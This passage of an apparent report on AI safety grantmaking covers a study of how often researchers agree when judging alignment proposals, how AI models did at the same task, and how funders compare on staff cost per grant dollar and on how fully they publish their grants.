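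Baig and colleagues then built a test for AI models from 92 pairs of proposals, each with a confident judge and a wide gap in scores. They estimate that other researchers agree with that judge on 77% of these pairs. They also give a more conventional figure of 83%, based on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the judge 60% of the time, and the others did about as well as chance. Some models changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when they saw the same two proposals in the opposite order.

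The 77% measures how often experts agreed with another expert, and only on pairs selected because one of the proposals seemed clearly better. It doesn't measure how often they choose the right alignment project. No one has carried out the projects, so that expert could be wrong about any of them.

Professional grantmakers may do better than these researchers. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the judges spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion. Grantmakers can take weeks, and they also learn about the people who would do the work, though SFF's evaluators skim many applications in far less than ten minutes. The proposals in the study also all came from one AI model, which may have made them unusually alike.

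### One judge, an average or a champion

How a funder should respond to disagreement depends on its cause. Baig and colleagues had an AI model sort 129 disagreements by main cause. In about a third of them, one judge had misread the proposal or didn't know about earlier work, or both had found the text confusing. More careful reading could settle most of these. In another 44%, the judges had different expectations about how a technique or a future AI would behave, or gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success. Experts can disagree about those things even when they understand each other.

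Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and every judge picks it with the same probability q, independently of the others. Two judges then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². The table shows the accuracy q that would produce the agreement Baig and colleagues measured.

| Judgements | Agreement | Accuracy of one judge | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 62% | 68% | 72% |
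| Strongly confident, after discussion | 68% | 80% | 90% | 94% |
| The 92 selected pairs | 77% | 87% | 95% | 98% |

On these assumptions, judges who agree barely more often than chance can still know something. But the figures are probably too high, because judges who share a mistake also agree. 53% is also so close to 50% that the judges' first impressions may contain no information.

A single decision-maker with 62% accuracy would choose the weaker of two projects 38% of the time. A rejection from one grantmaker is therefore weak evidence against a project, and the applicant has good reason to apply elsewhere. At Coefficient, a colleague who signs off on a grant after reading only the investigator's summary will share any misreading in it.

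When Baig and colleagues averaged confident researchers' scores with those of their discussion partners, agreement with the other pair didn't improve (57%, compared with 59%). This seems to conflict with the table, which suggests that a funder should let several people vote or average their scores, but the average covered only 44 pairs, too few to rule out a modest benefit. Averaging may not have helped because it keeps half of the mistake when one judge has misread a proposal, while a conversation can remove it. And when two judges want different things, their average is a compromise that may suit neither.

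The S-process often funds whatever one evaluator champions, which is riskier when scores are noisy. Suppose projects differ in quality by about as much as a typical evaluator's error. If one evaluator scores a project 2 points above average, the best guess is that it is 1 point above, because about half of a high score is usually luck. If 11 other evaluators have read the same application and on average found it ordinary, the best guess falls to about 0.15 points, because the champion's enthusiasm was probably mostly error.

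That reasoning doesn't apply if the champion knows something the others don't, perhaps from working with the applicant. Funders should therefore ask champions what they know, and give less weight to enthusiasm that comes from reading the same material as everyone else. The *TASTE* results also somewhat support SFF's rule that evaluators must meet before they settle their views. Lightcone Commons' optional meetings save time but may leave more misreadings uncorrected.

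### Money moved per staff member

Intermediaries are easier to compare by cost than by the quality of their grants, which nobody can measure well. The table uses Manifund's estimates of giving and full-time staff for 2026. The last column assumes that each staff member costs $250,000 a year, including overheads.

| Intermediary | Expected grants | Staff on AI safety | Grants per staff member | Staff cost as share of grants |
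|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $250M | 3 | $83M | 0.3% |
| Tactical Opportunities Fund | $40M | 1 | $40M | 0.6% |
| Lightcone Commons | $45M | 2 | $23M | 1.1% |
| Coefficient | $1B | 75 | $13M | 1.9% |
| Longview | $200M | 18 | $11M | 2.3% |
| SFF | $64M | 10 | $6M | 3.9% |
| Manifund | $8M | 2 | $4M | 6.3% |
| Transformative AI Fund | $4M | 1 | $4M | 6.3% |

Some of the differences reflect real efficiency. Renewing a $70 million grant to a group the staff already know may take no more work than investigating a new group for a $700,000 grant. Resolution's grant alone accounts for about $2 million of Coefficient's $13 million per person. A fund that makes small grants to strangers will always look inefficient by this measure, even if its grants do more good per dollar.

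A high figure can also mean that grants get little scrutiny. If a full-time job is 1,800 hours a year, Coefficient has about 135 hours of staff time for each $1 million it gives, and the OpenAI Foundation has about 22. The foundation is still hiring, so its hours per $1 million should rise. But if it finalises $250 million of grants with its present team, it will have to rely heavily on outside advice or on what applicants say about themselves.

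The ratio can also count people who don't choose grants. At SFF, 12 part-time evaluators choose the grants, while the ten employees who make it look well staffed mostly run the process and build the software. At Coefficient, grantmakers do a lot of work that doesn't lead directly to a grant. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* mentions advising grantees on strategy, writing memos, introducing people to each other and training new colleagues. This work lowers the money moved per person but may well improve the grants.

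Fees are a poor guide to these costs. Lightcone Commons' full fee, including the evaluators' share, would bring in $2.25 million on a $45 million round. Manifund's 5% fee on $8 million would bring in $400,000, which wouldn't cover its two staff at the assumed salary. Coefficient doesn't charge donors for advice, but it still has 75 people to pay.

The quality of the choices matters much more than the fee. A donor who pays 5% on top of each grant does more good by using an intermediary if its choices are more than 5% better than her own. On the same assumption, doubling Coefficient's AI staff would cost about $19 million a year, which would be worthwhile if it made $1 billion of grants 2% better. So Coefficient has reason to want a lower ratio, if it can find enough good people.

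None of these figures includes the time applicants spend applying. *Oh Laude-y!* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which 300 researchers each spend a day applying for a one-year fellowship, and together lose more research time than the fellowship provides. If each application to grantmaking.ai also took a day, applicants spent a total of about two and a half working years competing for $1 million, perhaps enough to pay ten researchers for a year. A short first stage reduces this loss. UK AISI, for example, invited only 101 of its 800 or more applicants to write a full proposal.

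### What funders publish

Outsiders can't check an intermediary's choices unless they know what it chose, and most public records have gaps.

| Intermediary | What outsiders can see | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 88 grants worth $287M for 2026 | Some of its largest grants |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 700 grants since 2017 | About 123 grants, and any full report on grants after March 2024 |
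| OpenAI Foundation | The recipients from its community fund | The recipients of its AI resilience grants |
| SFF | Every recipient, with amounts by track and funder | Reasons for each grant, and rejected applications |
| BlueDot | 851 small grants | About 330 more that BlueDot counts in its total |
| Lightcone Commons | What the first round funded | Evaluators' past records, which only funders can see |

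Besides Resolution's grant, Coefficient's public lists leave out the latest grants to Redwood and Jacob Tsimerman's institute. Together, the three missing grants equal more than four-fifths of the total listed for 2026. Coefficient or the grantee announced each of them elsewhere, so slow record-keeping is a likelier explanation than secrecy. But a researcher who used only the lists would be badly mistaken about where the money went. The lists also change without notice. The 2025 total for one of Coefficient's two AI-related funds fell by $12 million in two weeks, apparently because staff had changed the dates or categories of some grants.

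The entries are also short. Open Philanthropy's old database described its two grants to Timaeus in a couple of sentences, giving the amount, the group's theory and the hope that it might help with alignment. They didn't mention any doubts the investigator had or what result would count as success, so nobody could use them to check the investigator's judgement.

The Long-Term Future Fund reported on its grants better in its early years, then largely stopped. Its last full report covers May 2023 to March 2024. The fund's own chart counts 823 grants worth $35.5 million, but its database lists only 700, worth $30.6 million. The missing grants average about $40,000, close to the average of those listed, so the fund doesn't seem to have been hiding unusually large ones. If grantees asked for privacy as rarely as they did in late 2021, their requests would explain fewer than half of the missing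 grants.

The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), published on 1 October, named all 163 nonprofits that would share $50 million for community services, the arts and local journalism. A month later, the foundation still hadn't named the recipients of the AI resilience grants it had described in June. Some of those grants may fund sensitive work, but probably not all of them do.

SFF's tables are the most useful of these records for following the money. They list the amount each recipient got and the track and funder it came from. SFF also revises them openly. It cut the 2026 total by about $1.5 million in the weeks after the announcement, and it warns on the page that details may change. But SFF doesn't publish evaluators' reasons for liking a project, and two of the 12 evaluators in 2026 were anonymous.

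Manifund has begun to fill the gaps in other funders' records. Its Trace database, launched in August 2026, covers more than 4,900 grants from over 800 funders, worth $3.5 billion. But Trace can't list what funders never disclose. For example, Manifund estimates that the Tactical Opportunities Fund has given $47 million, but can itemise only 9% of it.

Large funders could afford to test their choices properly. Coefficient, for example, could write down what it expects from each project when it decides whether to fund it. Three years later, it could ask three outside researchers to assess 20 funded and 20 rejected projects without telling them which were which. If each researcher spent five hours on each project, the work would take 600 hours and cost about $90,000 at $150 an hour. That is less than a hundredth of 1% of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI in 2026. The researchers would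 recognise some of the projects, and 40 is too few to detect a small difference, but the test should still show whether the rejected projects had done just as well as the funded ones.
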